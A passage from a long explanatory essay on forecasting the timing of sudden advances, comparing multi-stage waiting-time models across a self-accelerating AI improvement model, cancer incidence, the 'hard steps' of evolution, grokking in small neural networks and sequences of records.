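which gives a CV of 0.37 and an apparent number of stages of about 7. This agrees with the Aldous–Shepp bound, which sets only a minimum, but the true number is infinite. Most of the stages are so short that they hardly affect the total, and the first three doublings account for 80% of the variance.

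The apparent number of stages depends almost entirely on the size of the improvements. Li and colleagues varied this size while keeping the initial pace of progress the same.

| Gain from each improvement | Mean wait, months | CV | Apparent number of stages | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 0.04 | 515 | practically 0 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 0.14 | 54 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 0.37 | 7 | 14% |
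| Tenfold | 25.2 | 0.65 | 2.4 | 20% |

Li and colleagues note that what counts as one improvement is a modelling choice, and that the size of an improvement does not correspond directly to anything observable. The same research could be described as a hundred small improvements or a single large one, and the forecaster's uncertainty about the date would differ greatly between the two descriptions.

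### An exact gamma with nothing to count

Improvements can also vary in size. Li and colleagues show that the explosion time has exactly a gamma distribution, with shape b + 1, if the chance that an improvement exceeds a fraction x of current capability is $(1+x)^{-b\varepsilon}$. These sizes follow a Lomax distribution, the power law that arose earlier from exponential waits with an uncertain rate.

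The reason is that, after the first improvement, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. In units of the first improvement's mean wait, the explosion time Z satisfies

$$Z \overset{d}{=} E + Y Z',$$

where the symbol means "has the same distribution as", E is an exponential wait with mean 1, Z′ is an independent copy of Z, and Y is the factor by which the improvement shortens everything that follows. With Lomax sizes, Y has a beta distribution with parameters b and 1. Multiplying a gamma variable of shape b + 1 by an independent Y gives a gamma of shape b, and adding the exponential wait brings the shape back to b + 1. A gamma of that shape therefore solves the equation.

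With b = 6 and ε = 0.39, about 20% of improvements more than double capability. The explosion time has a gamma distribution with shape 7, and its mean is about 19 months if the initial pace is the same as before. This is also the Erlang distribution for seven equal stages, so the seven-stage model would perfectly fit even unlimited data on total waits. But the process has infinitely many steps, and the shape is 7 because of how quickly large improvements become rare.

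### Uncertainty that does not shrink

The two processes would look different to someone who could date each improvement. In a seven-stage Erlang process, the expected remaining time falls by the same amount after each stage, while its CV rises from 0.38 at the start to 1 when one stage is left. In the self-accelerating process with equal doublings, the CV of the remaining time stays at 0.37.

Li and colleagues prove this by the same scaling argument. The remaining process is always a sped-up version of the original, so the uncertainty shrinks in months but not as a proportion of the time left. At the start of the doubling example, the mean wait is 19 months, with a 90% range of 9.7 to 31.9. By the time a doubling takes one month on average, the mean remaining wait is 4.2 months, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1.

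This makes late preparation risky. A response that takes 12 months has to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. The example starts at 4.5 months, when it would already be too late to begin.

Those ranges assume a known exponent, and uncertainty about the exponent makes a much larger difference. When ε is close to zero, the mean wait is roughly inversely proportional to ε, so a wait longer than t requires ε to be below some constant divided by t. If the forecaster's probability density for ε is positive and continuous at zero, the probability of such a wait shrinks like 1/t, so doubling an already long wait only halves the probability of exceeding it. The mean wait is then infinite, even if the forecaster is certain that ε is positive.

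Li and colleagues illustrate this with a range of estimates that Chan and colleagues cite. Under a distribution matched to that range, the probability of a positive exponent is 74%. If it is positive, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. These figures leave out the random timing of individual improvements, which adds only an exponential tail.

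The model also leaves out limits on computing power and data, and its results are sensitive to delays. If each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it helps with research, capability stays finite at every date, so there is no explosion time to forecast. Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the number of doublings achieved so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Li and colleagues present all their dates as illustrations rather than forecasts.

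### Seven stages of cancer, or two

Cancer researchers have faced the same problem since the 1950s, with far better data than AI forecasters have. *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954) plotted death rates from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales against age. Death rates from cancers of the oesophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas rose roughly as the sixth power of age between 25 and 74. Under an exact sixth-power law, the rate at 70 would be 64 times the rate at 35.

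A multi-stage process explains this. If a cell must go through k rare changes in order, the density of its waiting time grows as $t^{k-1}$ while t is short compared with the average wait. A person has many cells, and the first to complete all k changes causes the cancer, so the person's hazard is roughly this density multiplied by the number of cells. A sixth power therefore suggests seven changes. The measured powers ranged from 4.97 to 6.48, which Armitage and Doll considered consistent with six or seven changes.

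Armitage and Doll also explained why this didn't prove there were seven stages. Fewer stages would fit if the rate of at least one change increased with age. For example, three stages at constant rates give a hazard proportional to the square of age. If the last rate instead grows as the fourth power of age, the hazard is again proportional to the sixth power. Coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcers showed similar increases with age, and they found it hard to believe that all these diseases shared one mechanism.

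Three years later, *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1957) matched the same curves with only two stages. In this model, the first change makes a cell's descendants multiply slightly faster than their neighbours, and cancer follows when one of those descendants undergoes a second change. The second change becomes more likely as the number of altered cells grows. This resembles the feedback in Li and colleagues' model, but here the growth speeds up only the one remaining step. The best fits implied that the number of altered cells doubled about every five years.

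With that doubling time and one of Armitage and Doll's fitted settings, cancer incidence rises about 45-fold between ages 30 and 60, compared with 32-fold under a fifth-power law and 64-fold under a sixth-power law. They judged the overall fit no worse than that of the multi-stage theory's straight lines. They had no experimental evidence for more than two stages, but they didn't claim to have proved the two-stage theory.

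Later work used measured mutation rates to choose between models that fitted the data. Little (2010), in *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution*, describes how Moolgavkar and Luebeck fitted several models to colon cancer data. Models with five or six stages fitted well, as did models with two or three mutations and growing groups of altered cells. But the five- and six-stage models required mutation rates at least a hundred times higher than those measured in experiments, and the two-mutation model required rates at least a hundred times lower. The rates required by the three-mutation model were closest to the measured ones.

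The comparison was not quite decisive. Little points out that experiments measure mutations at one place in the genome, while a "stage" in the model might result from damage at any of several places, which would make the higher rates less implausible. The incidence curve alone could not have settled the question, because it determines only three combinations of the two-mutation model's five parameters.

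Genome sequencing has since allowed more direct counts. *Only three driver gene mutations are required* (2015) combined sequencing with epidemiological data and estimated that lung and colon cancers require three successive mutations, about half the number the classic age curves had suggested. Another sequencing study, reported by Medical News Today, estimated that about ten mutations typically drive a colorectal cancer. These estimates may count different things, because a mutation can help a tumour grow without being one of the steps it needs. Researchers therefore still have to decide which mutations count as stages, even when they can observe them directly.

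The order of the stages is uncertain too. *Cancer and ageing in mice and men* argues that the changes need not happen in a fixed order and that the rate of each may depend on which others have already occurred. An early change that damages DNA repair, for instance, would speed up later ones. A cancer's incidence could therefore rise as a smooth power of age even if the required changes occur in parallel and some speed up others.

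### The hard steps of evolution

The physicist Brandon Carter's count of the stages in the evolution of intelligent life rests on a single waiting time. In 1983 he noticed that human beings appeared about halfway through the Sun's roughly ten-billion-year life. If evolution usually produced intelligent observers much faster than that, they should have appeared on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that the typical time must be much longer than the Sun's life, and that we see an early success because only planets with successes have anyone to notice. He explained the long typical time by a few "hard steps". His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes each one as "against the odds within the allowed time".

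The calculation uses the same early power law as the cancer models. With n hard steps, the chance of finishing them all by time t is proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that finish before a deadline T, the average finishing time is therefore

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,T.$$

With one hard step, the average arrival is halfway to the deadline, and with four it is 80% of the way there. Carter first proposed one or two hard steps.

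The estimate later rose because researchers changed the deadline, not because they had discovered new steps in the history of life. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes how newer models of the Earth cut the estimated time remaining for complex life from about 5 billion years to between 1.0 and 1.9 billion. With these deadlines, humans arrived 70 to 80% of the way through the available time, or slightly later. Setting the average arrival time equal to the 4.6 billion years elapsed gives about one step with the old deadline and between 2.4 and 4.6 with the new ones.

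A single arrival is also consistent with a very wide range of step counts. Suppose humans arrived 80% of the way to the deadline. This would not be especially surprising under either a one-step process, which would produce an arrival at least that late 20% of the time, or a ten-step process, which would produce one at least that early 11% of the time.

Supporters of the model also cite the timing of five popular candidates for the unlikely steps, which are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each appears to have happened only once, and the gaps between them are fairly even, averaging 0.84 billion years. The model predicts that when several unlikely steps all happen on a planet before a deadline, they will on average be spread evenly over the available time, whichever step is hardest.

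Mills and colleagues propose that there may be no hard steps at all, and that each transition happened fairly readily once the environment allowed it. People need an atmosphere with more than half of today's oxygen, for example, and the Earth has reliably had that much only for about the last 9% of its history. On this view, humans arrived late because the environment could not support them earlier.

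Such a delay can make a stage model greatly overestimate the number of stages. Suppose an AI capability is impossible for four years because computers are too slow, and then needs a single memoryless stage averaging one year. The mean wait is five years and the variance is 1, so the apparent number of stages is 25. Measuring the wait from when computers become fast enough would reduce the estimate to one.

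Finding only one instance of a step is also weaker evidence that it was difficult than it seems. Other lineages may have made the same transition and then died out without a trace, or the first lineage to succeed may have taken the available resources and prevented later ones from developing. Mills and colleagues give the example of photosynthesis in plants and algae, which biologists long traced to a unique merger between a complex cell and a bacterium. Biologists have since found an amoeba whose ancestors independently acquired a similar photosynthetic structure about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had gone extinct, the first merger would still look unique.

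Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, but propose testing it by working out the conditions that each transition required, dating when the Earth first met them, and looking for signs of life on other planets. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. The dates of the transitions on Earth can't be used to distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a late arrival.

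### When a stage count is defensible

The best evidence for a stage count comes from observing the stages separately or changing them one at a time. For example, *Cancer Evolution* explains that the difference in incidence between hereditary and non-hereditary retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer, led to the theory that the disease needs two mutations. Children with the hereditary form are born with the first mutation in every cell, so one stage is already complete. While the chance of the disease is small, it should therefore grow in proportion to age for them and to the square of age for everyone else. The pattern of waits changes as the theory predicts. Children with the inherited mutation have a much higher risk, and Little reports that more than 60% of hereditary cases affect both eyes.

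Researchers can run the same kind of test on training runs. If a jump needs several stages in strict order, the time saved by completing each one in advance should add up to the whole mean wait. If it instead has three parallel needs that take an average of one year each, completing any one in advance cuts the mean wait from 1.83 years to 1.5. The three savings add up to only one year, which would show that the needs were not successive stages. In Gopalani and Hu's network, the attention pattern alone accounted for the whole plateau, which suggests a single gradual bottleneck.

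Observing the stages also lets us check whether their durations are independent. If they are, their variances should add up to the variance of the total wait. A larger total variance means that when one stage is slow, the others tend to be slow too.

Separate measurements of the rates can help determine the number of stages when the stages are hidden. *Multistage carcinogenesis in occupational cholangiocarcinoma* studied a bile-duct cancer caused by exposure at work. Its model matched both the number of cases and the measured mutation frequencies with three stages, but not with four. The result is fairly uncertain because the mutation frequencies came from only 11 workplace cancers and four ordinary ones. Still, such evidence can rule out a stage count that fits the waiting times well.

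When an advance happens only once for a whole field, nobody can rerun the history with one stage already complete to test how many stages it needed. Spreading probability over several stage counts, and over processes with parallel requirements, competing routes or feedback, is therefore more honest than choosing the count that fits best. This will usually give more probability to very early and very late jumps than any fixed number of equal stages allows.

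## Testing the models on jumps inside training runs

Researchers can measure how much the wait for a jump varies by repeating a training run and changing only its seed, a number that fixes the random starting weights and usually the order of the data. This makes training runs the best place to test whether jumps arrive memorylessly, in stages or in some other way.

### No early finishers in a million runs

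The largest sample is still the million sparse parity runs of Barak and colleagues. No runs succeeded near the start, and the waiting times had a heavy upper tail. If "near the start" means the first tenth of the mean wait, a memoryless search would have produced about 95,000 successes in that period. A search with three equal stages would have produced 3,600, and one with five stages about 170. Eight stages would reduce the number to two, but only 1% of runs would then take more than twice the mean, which doesn't fit a heavy upper tail.

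The lack of early successes also limits how much time can be saved by running several copies at once. If waits were memoryless, the first success among ten copies would arrive ten times as fast on average. Barak and colleagues point out that the sharp lower edge of the waiting times rules out such a speed-up, and they found that making the network wider also stopped helping beyond a certain size.

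Much of the spread in the million waits came from the starting weights, so a mixture distribution describes the waits best. Each set of starting weights has its own fairly predictable wait, and some sets take much longer than others. Barak and colleagues proved that, for a simplified network, the error stays at 49% or more, barely better than guessing, for nearly all of the time before success.

### Two stages or 156

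*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) studied grokking in small networks without attention, trained on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. It covered 384 combinations of task, network width, learning rate, share of the equations used for training, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Each combination ran once, for up to 150,000 steps. Training broke down in 28 runs. Of the other 356, 297 reached 95% accuracy on unseen equations and 59 had not by the end, so their waiting times are censored.

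Kataria fitted a Weibull distribution to all 356 waits, with a scale that depended on the settings. Its survival function is

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/b)^c},$$

where b is the scale and c the shape. The hazard is proportional to $t^{c-1}$, so a shape of 1 gives the exponential. The fitted shape was 1.4. With 297 completed waits, its standard error should be about 0.06, so a constant hazard is a clearly worse description. A Weibull with this shape has a CV of 0.72, which gives an apparent number of stages of about two.

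Kataria also repeated ten of the settings with five seeds each. Within a setting, the median CV was only 8%. The lower bound on the number of phases is then

$$n \ge \frac{1}{0.08^2} \approx 156.$$

The same experiment therefore appears to involve either two stages or at least 156, depending on which waits one compares.

The difference comes from how well the statistical model predicts each setting. Even if every setting had a fixed wait, the waits would scatter around the model's predictions if those were imperfect. When Kataria predicted settings left out of the fit, the typical error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. If the errors are log-normal with a typical factor of 1.5, they produce a CV of 0.66 and an apparent number of stages of 2.3, even with no randomness in training. Prediction errors are therefore enough to explain the rising hazard, which Kataria interprets as a sign that networks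 speed up once their transition begins.

A simple power law in the settings explained 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the wait, while seeds accounted for 1 to 2%. The power law probably misses how the settings combine, since adding interactions between them raised the explained share to 82%. Kataria attributes much of the variation left unexplained by the power law to training settings outside the sweep, but those were the same in every run, so they can't explain why the runs differed.

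The choice between the two distributions depends on whether the forecaster has already seen runs with the same settings. If the settings are new and the expected wait is 10,000 steps, the Weibull gives a 28% chance of a jump before step 5,000. If several runs with exactly the same settings have jumped after an average of 10,000 steps, with a CV of 8%, a jump before step 5,000 is practically impossible, and the chance of one before step 8,000 is about 0.6%.

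The 8% figure is less reliable for very short waits. The text gives 18% as the largest CV within a setting, but the table includes one of 68%, from a setting where four successful runs averaged just 350 steps. In another fast setting, all five runs have a recorded wait of exactly 300 steps, probably because of how often the experiment measured accuracy.

### More variation between seeds

Waits were much less regular in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026). Each input to a small transformer contained a string of characters with several possible answers and a two-character selector that determined which was correct. The model first learned to spread its guesses evenly over the possible answers, ignoring the selector. Its error then stayed flat, often for thousands of steps, until it began to use the selector and the error fell almost to zero. Across nine conditions with three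 seeds each, CVs ranged from 22% to 71%, with a median of 31%.

A CV estimated from only three runs is very imprecise. If waits follow roughly a bell curve, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half to six times the measured value. A measured CV of 31% could therefore come from a process with 38 apparent stages or from one with fewer than one. The CVs of nine such samples could easily range from 22% to 71% even if every condition had the same true CV.

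Averaging the squared CVs of all nine samples gives a combined CV of 41%, with an interval of roughly 31 to 61%, which corresponds to about three to ten apparent stages. If the waits were exponential, the chance of all nine samples having a CV of 71% or less would be about 0.03%. This is strong evidence against a memoryless wait, though selection weakens it somewhat. Sahasrabudhe lists only conditions in which all three seeds succeeded within 50,000 steps, which removes some of the longest waits. Eight of the nine conditions used a higher learning rate than the standard one, close to the point where training began to fail, so ordinary runs may be more regular.

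Two studies trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran ten seeds with the same settings, and the jump came after 1,840 steps on average. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) ran three seeds at each of six levels of weight decay.

| Experiment | Seeds per setting | CV of the wait | Apparent number of stages |
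|---|---|---|---|
| Kataria, median of ten settings | 5 | 8% | 156 |
| Truong and colleagues, from the start of training | 10 | 12% | 73 |
| Truong and colleagues, from memorisation | 10 | 19% | 29 |
| Yang, six settings combined | 3 | 23% | 20 |
| Sahasrabudhe, nine conditions combined | 3 | 41% | 6 |

The second and third rows describe the same ten runs. Nine of them had memorised their training equations by step 800, so measuring the wait from memorisation removes a nearly constant part of it. The mean falls by almost half while the standard deviation hardly changes, and more than half of the apparent stages disappear. Anyone who treated the stages as real would have to explain why 44 of them finished during the first 800 steps with almost no variation.

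### What sets the average wait

Settings affect the wait far more than random seeds do. In Kataria's power law, doubling the share of equations used for training cuts the wait to about a quarter. Doubling the weight decay divides it by 1.6, doubling the learning rate by 1.4, and doubling the network's width by only 1.2.

Other grokking experiments agree on the direction of these effects but not on their size. Under Kataria's power law, reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 makes the wait about 4 times as long. Truong and colleagues found that it became 6 times as long, rising from 2,100 to 12,700 steps, and Yang found that it became 17 times as long, rising from 8,900 to about 147,000. Their experiments used almost the same network, task and learning rate, but Yang trained on 30% of the equations and Truong and colleagues on 50%. When Yang raised that share to 50%, the wait at a weight decay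 of 1.0 fell from 8,900 steps to 1,250, whereas Kataria's power law predicts a fall to about 3,100.

Several claims that grokking never happens under weak weight decay may only reflect short experiments. Truong and colleagues saw no jumps at a weight decay of 0.01 within 15,000 steps, but their trend line implies a wait of more than 100,000. Yang stopped the runs without weight decay at 50,000 steps, a third of the average wait for a jump at a weight decay of 0.1. Kataria conjectures that weight decay below about 1.0 suppresses generalisation however long training lasts. But all ten of Truong and colleagues' runs at 0.1 succeeded, and Yang's runs at 0.1 took almost as long on average as the maximum training length in Kataria's experiments. As in the recurrent-memory study, stopping runs at a fixed length can make slow learning look like failure.

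Very strong weight decay seems to prevent the jump, or at least delay it greatly. At a weight decay of 2.0, only three of Truong and colleagues' ten runs made the jump, after about 44,000 steps on average, and at 5.0 none did. The penalty shrank the weights too fast for the networks to memorise the training equations properly first.

Some effects reverse on other tasks. More training data shortens the wait for grokking, but in Sahasrabudhe's selector task the wait grew slightly faster than the amount of data, from 450 steps with 3,000 examples to 8,750 with 36,000. This is probably because extra equations make the rule of modular addition easier to find, while the answers in the selector task are arbitrary, so the network has to memorise every extra example. A higher learning rate also lengthened the wait in the selector task, from 2,100 steps at the lowest rate to 7,550 at the highest rate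 that worked.

Repetition in the training data also affects when a jump occurs. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained transformers to find one item in a list of pairs and return its partner. Repeating the relevant item within the list cut the time before the jump by up to a factor of four, and using some items more often across the training data cut it by up to a factor of two. With too much repetition, the network learned shortcuts that failed on ordinary lists.

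In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) found a similar effect in 75 transformers with 26 million parameters each. Their artificial documents gave an item a value, repeated that value several times and later replaced it, and the network had to return the newest value. Many networks first learned to copy whatever was at a fixed distance from the end, which gave the right answer a third of the time in the easiest settings. They then learned to look up the item, and their accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

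| Repeats of the old value | Average step of the jump, for each of three seeds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4,220 to 6,100 |
| 5 | 1,740 to 2,660 |
| 8 | 740 to 1,180 |

These ranges don't overlap, so the effect of the data on timing is clear even with three seeds. The plateau before the jump also involved some learning, because the network was using a different method that had reached its limit.

### Delays without random stages

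Several theories produce a long wait from equations that contain no stages and little or no randomness. The theory of Truong and colleagues starts from the observation that a network which has memorised its training data has larger weights than one that has found the general rule. Weight decay gradually closes this gap. Let V be the sum of the squared weights, falling from $V_{\text{mem}}$ at memorisation to $V_{\text{post}}$ after the jump. If V shrinks by a constant fraction γ per step, the delay is

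$$t = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}.$$

In ten runs, V did shrink almost perfectly exponentially, and γ differed between seeds by only about 5%. Across 49 runs with seven moduli, the correlation between predicted and measured delays was 0.91.

The formula is less accurate when the task changes. For multiplication modulo 97, the delay was 3.5 times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger weights that multiplication needs, but their measured weights and shrinking rates imply a delay only about 13% longer, so something else must account for most of the difference.

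They also used the formula to predict the delay in 60 runs, making each prediction at the moment of memorisation. The average error was 35%, and 57 of the 60 predictions were too long. The actual delays had a CV of about 19%, so using the average delay of earlier runs as the prediction would have given a typical error of only about 15%. A theory like this is more useful for settings that nobody has tried, so its failure on multiplication is more serious.

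Yang explains the delay as a slow escape from a balanced state that is already unstable, like a pencil standing on its point. Near such a state, a small imbalance $x_0$ grows exponentially at some rate r, and the jump becomes visible when it reaches a level B. The wait is then

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{B}{x_0}.$$

This kind of wait is very regular because it depends on the logarithm of the imbalance's starting size. Suppose the imbalance has to grow a millionfold, and its starting size typically differs between seeds by a factor of two. The wait then has a CV of about 5%, because ln 2 is 5% of ln 1,000,000. From that CV, an analyst would infer about 400 stages, although the process has none. If the growth rate also differs between seeds, the seeds with slow growth create a long upper tail like the one in the parity experiments.

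This account explains why a long wait can be predictable, but it doesn't give numerical predictions. Yang found that the wait was proportional to weight decay raised to the power −1.23, and describes this as a measurement for one task rather than a prediction of the theory.

Zucchet and colleagues went further and derived the length of the plateau from the data. In their simplest task, only one item in a sequence of length L matters. The network has to learn to attend to that item and also what to do with it. Let a be the extra attention score on the right item and w the progress on using it. Early in training,

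$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+a}{L\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{w}{L\sqrt{d}},$$

where d is the number of values that describe each item. Each quantity speeds up the growth of the other, so both eventually grow exponentially at rate $1/(L\sqrt{d})$. Longer sequences slow this down because the network at first spreads its attention evenly, and the right item gets only 1/L of it. The time until the error has fallen by a fraction ε is

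$$t = \frac{L\sqrt{d}}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon L\sqrt{d}\right),$$

so doubling the length of the sequence slightly more than doubles the plateau.

In complete transformers, the plateau still followed a power law, but it grew as the 0.80 power of sequence length and the 1.29 power of d. Both exponents changed with the training method and architecture. The item-finding task also shows that counting stages from a diagram of the finished network can give the wrong number. The task needs two separate attention patterns, but the network learned them together and its accuracy jumped only once.

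This does not rule out stages in training. A hidden score that drifts steadily towards a threshold with little noise would also give regular waits. But a low CV within a setting is not evidence for stages when smooth growth explains it with fewer assumptions.

### Signs of progress during the plateau

If a network is making hidden progress, measuring that progress might show when the jump will happen. Barak and colleagues tracked how far any single weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily while the error stayed flat. The distance behaved differently when they trained the network on random labels, which it could not learn from.

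To test whether the network had begun to use the selector, Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors between examples and checked whether the error got worse. Shuffling first had an effect, on average, about halfway through the wait. Someone who saw this effect at step 2,000 could expect the jump at around step 4,200, with a typical range of about 3,200 to 5,900. Accuracy on individual strings gave much less warning. Halfway through the wait, the network had learned none of 200 sampled strings well, and by one and a half times the wait it had learned most of them.

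Other measures are less useful for predicting timing. Yang fits a set of clusters to the network's internal activity and calculates when the activity is spread out enough to separate into groups. In all 15 runs of the main comparison, it crossed this threshold within the first 60 steps. Three of those runs had no weight decay. They had not jumped after 50,000 steps, yet they ended with higher values of the measure than any run that jumped. Crossing the threshold may be necessary for a jump, but it is almost no help in predicting when one will come.

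Across 14 of Kataria's runs, the norm of the weights (the square root of V) had fallen to a median of 42% of its value at memorisation by the time the network generalised, and to between 31% and 54% in half of the runs. Networks whose weights shrank faster jumped sooner, but the norm at memorisation did not predict the wait.

A progress measure needs to improve on a simple baseline, such as the distribution of waits in earlier runs with the same settings. It also has to work on runs that fail, because a measure chosen by looking only at successful runs will appear more reliable than it is.

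### What a single run can hide

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) shows how easily a few runs can lead to wrong conclusions. Ootani trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on modular arithmetic and counted a run as successful if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen cases. Early runs suggested three findings, but none held in a larger experiment.

| Early finding | Larger experiment |
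|---|---|
| The network cannot learn a certain four-number task | It failed in all ten runs with about 8% of cases for training, but succeeded in all five with 40% |
| The number of processor threads determines success | 74 of 300 runs succeeded with one thread and 81 of 300 with four |
| A graphics processor suppresses grokking | 85 of 100 runs succeeded on a graphics processor and 86 of 100 on an ordinary one |

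Ootani blames all three errors on differences between seeds. That is convincing for the second and third, but the first seems to have come mainly from a shortage of training data, which more seeds alone would not have revealed.

Some individual runs had different outcomes even when the totals stayed the same. Switching from one thread to four changed the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds, and switching processors changed it for 19 of 100. Changing the number of threads alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. For some seeds, a tiny rounding difference decided whether the network succeeded within the budget. The seed therefore doesn't fully determine the wait, so a probability is the right kind of forecast even for a program with no deliberate randomness left.

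Some of these outcomes probably changed only because the timing of the jump changed. Each run stopped after at most 1,500 passes through the training data, so a jump that would have come slightly later counts as a failure. In ten runs that all succeeded, the jump came between about pass 320 and pass 760, which suggests a CV of roughly 26%. Success rates from small groups are also imprecise, and Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points between groups of ten seeds as noise.

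Predicting when a jump will come is also different from predicting what the network will have learned. Liao and Liang's training data largely determined when the jump came, but not which rule the network adopted. The newest value in their documents was always the rarest one too, so a network could get every training document right by choosing either the newest value or the rarest. Edited documents that separated the two rules gave very different results for different seeds. In one setting, the network appeared to follow rarity on 10% of the edited documents with one seed and 98% with another, even though accuracy on ordinary documents was at least 99.9% in both cases.

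### From small networks to frontier models

All of these experiments reject a constant hazard where they can test it, but they support different replacements.

| Waits | Reasonable model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity, across starting weights | A mixture, or a log-normal with a long upper tail | Exponential, or a few equal stages |
| Grokking, repeated runs of one setting | A narrow distribution around the average of earlier runs | Exponential, or any phase-type model with few phases |
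| Grokking, across settings | A Weibull or a gamma with shape near 2, around a predicted wait | Exponential, or a count of real stages |
| Selector task, across seeds | Many families with a CV of about 0.3 to 0.6 | Exponential |

A gamma distribution can therefore describe grokking waits well across settings, but its shape parameter mostly measures how good the predictions are. A better formula for the average wait would raise the shape parameter without any change in how networks learn.

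The specific numbers probably do not apply to frontier models. The exponents differ even between two small transformers on the same task, and more data has opposite effects in grokking and the selector task. Zucchet and colleagues note that most reports of sudden abilities in large models plot performance against total computing power, which combines model size with training time. So it is unclear whether those jumps resemble the ones that occur as a small network trains longer. Ootani also leaves open whether rounding errors matter as much in large networks, where they may average out.

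The results from the Pythia language models show that sudden jumps and differences between seeds also occur outside modular arithmetic, although those models are small by current standards and the task was artificial.

The difference between repeating a setting and trying a new one matters more for frontier models than any fitted exponent. Developers rarely train a frontier model twice with the same settings, and each generation changes the size, the data and the training method together. The uncertainty of a forecast should therefore reflect how far predictions for new settings tend to miss, rather than the narrow spread between seeds. Even with hundreds of earlier runs to learn from, such predictions for Kataria's small networks typically missed by a factor of about 1.5.

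## Testing the models on sequences of records

People who compete for the best result on a task can copy the leader, learn from failures and give up when progress looks hopeless. Sequences of records therefore show how the chance of an advance depends on what others have already tried. Repeated training runs can't show this because they don't influence one another.

### Records in nine domains

Yin and Wang collected the largest set of such sequences. Their nine domains differ greatly in how many attempts each task received.

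| Domain | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Computational biomedicine | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data science on Kaggle | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data science on TopCoder | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Contests on hard computing problems | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
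| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, supplied 85% of the attempts. AI benchmarks supplied 0.15%.

Two simple theories give a range for how fast records should accumulate. If every attempt is a random draw from the same distribution, each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best of them. The nth attempt is therefore a record with probability 1/n, and the expected number of records grows like the logarithm of n, reaching about 7.5 after 1,000 attempts and 9.8 after 10,000. If every attempt instead has a constant chance of beating the best, ten times as many attempts give ten times as many records on average. In all nine domains, records accumulated faster than the logarithm of n but more slowly than n.

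The waits between records were very uneven. Starting from each attempt in turn, Yin and Wang counted how many more attempts it took to set the next record. The probability of a wait of length w fell roughly as a power of w, with an exponent between 2 and 3, so a long wait was four to eight times more common than one twice as long. After they divided each domain's waits by their average, all nine domains followed nearly the same curve.

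The number of records also varied a lot between tasks in the same domain. If records arrived independently, the variance of that number could be no larger than its mean, but in the data the variance grew roughly as the square of the mean. The spread between tasks therefore stayed large relative to the average, however many attempts accumulated, and a domain's average pace was little help in predicting the pace of any one task.

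### Radical resets and small refinements

Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a model of two kinds of attempt:

1. A solution has a very large number of components. Each has a score between 0 and 1, and a weighted sum of the scores gives the solution's performance.
2. With a fixed probability, the next attempt is radical, and the innovator draws new random scores for every component.
3. Otherwise the attempt is incremental. The innovator copies the best solution so far and draws a new score for one component.
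4. If the new score is higher, the attempt sets a record and the next refinement moves to another component. If not, the next refinement tries the same component again.

The last step produces both bursts of records and long gaps between them. A fresh component has an ordinary score that is easy to beat, so one record often leads quickly to another. A component that has survived many attempts to improve it probably has a very high score, and the innovators keep it until someone beats it or a radical attempt succeeds.

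Suppose n attempts have taken place, the last Q of them without a record. If all Q had been refinements, the current component's score would be the best of about Q random draws. The chance that it also survives the next w draws is about Q/(Q + w), because the highest of all Q + w draws is equally likely to fall anywhere among them. The same reasoning gives n/(n + w) for radical attempts. Only some attempts are of each kind, but the proportions apply equally to the past and the future, so they cancel. The probability of no record in the next w attempts is therefore about

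$$\frac{n}{n+w}\cdot\frac{Q}{Q+w}.$$

For waits longer than Q but shorter than n, only the second factor changes much, and the density falls like $w^{-2}$. For waits much longer than n, both factors shrink and the density falls like $w^{-3}$. These two exponents are the ends of the observed range.

The model also explains the number of records. A fresh component survives w refinements with probability about 1/(1 + w). Summing this probability over all w below n gives an average wait of about ln n, so n attempts produce roughly n/ln n records, up to a constant factor. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of records by about 7.5, which is between the predictions of the two simple theories.

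Yin and Wang make the quite strong assumption that radical attempts differ from one another by more than all the accumulated refinements add up to. Without it, a mature solution with thousands of refinements would be almost impossible to beat by starting again.

### Opposite lessons from silence

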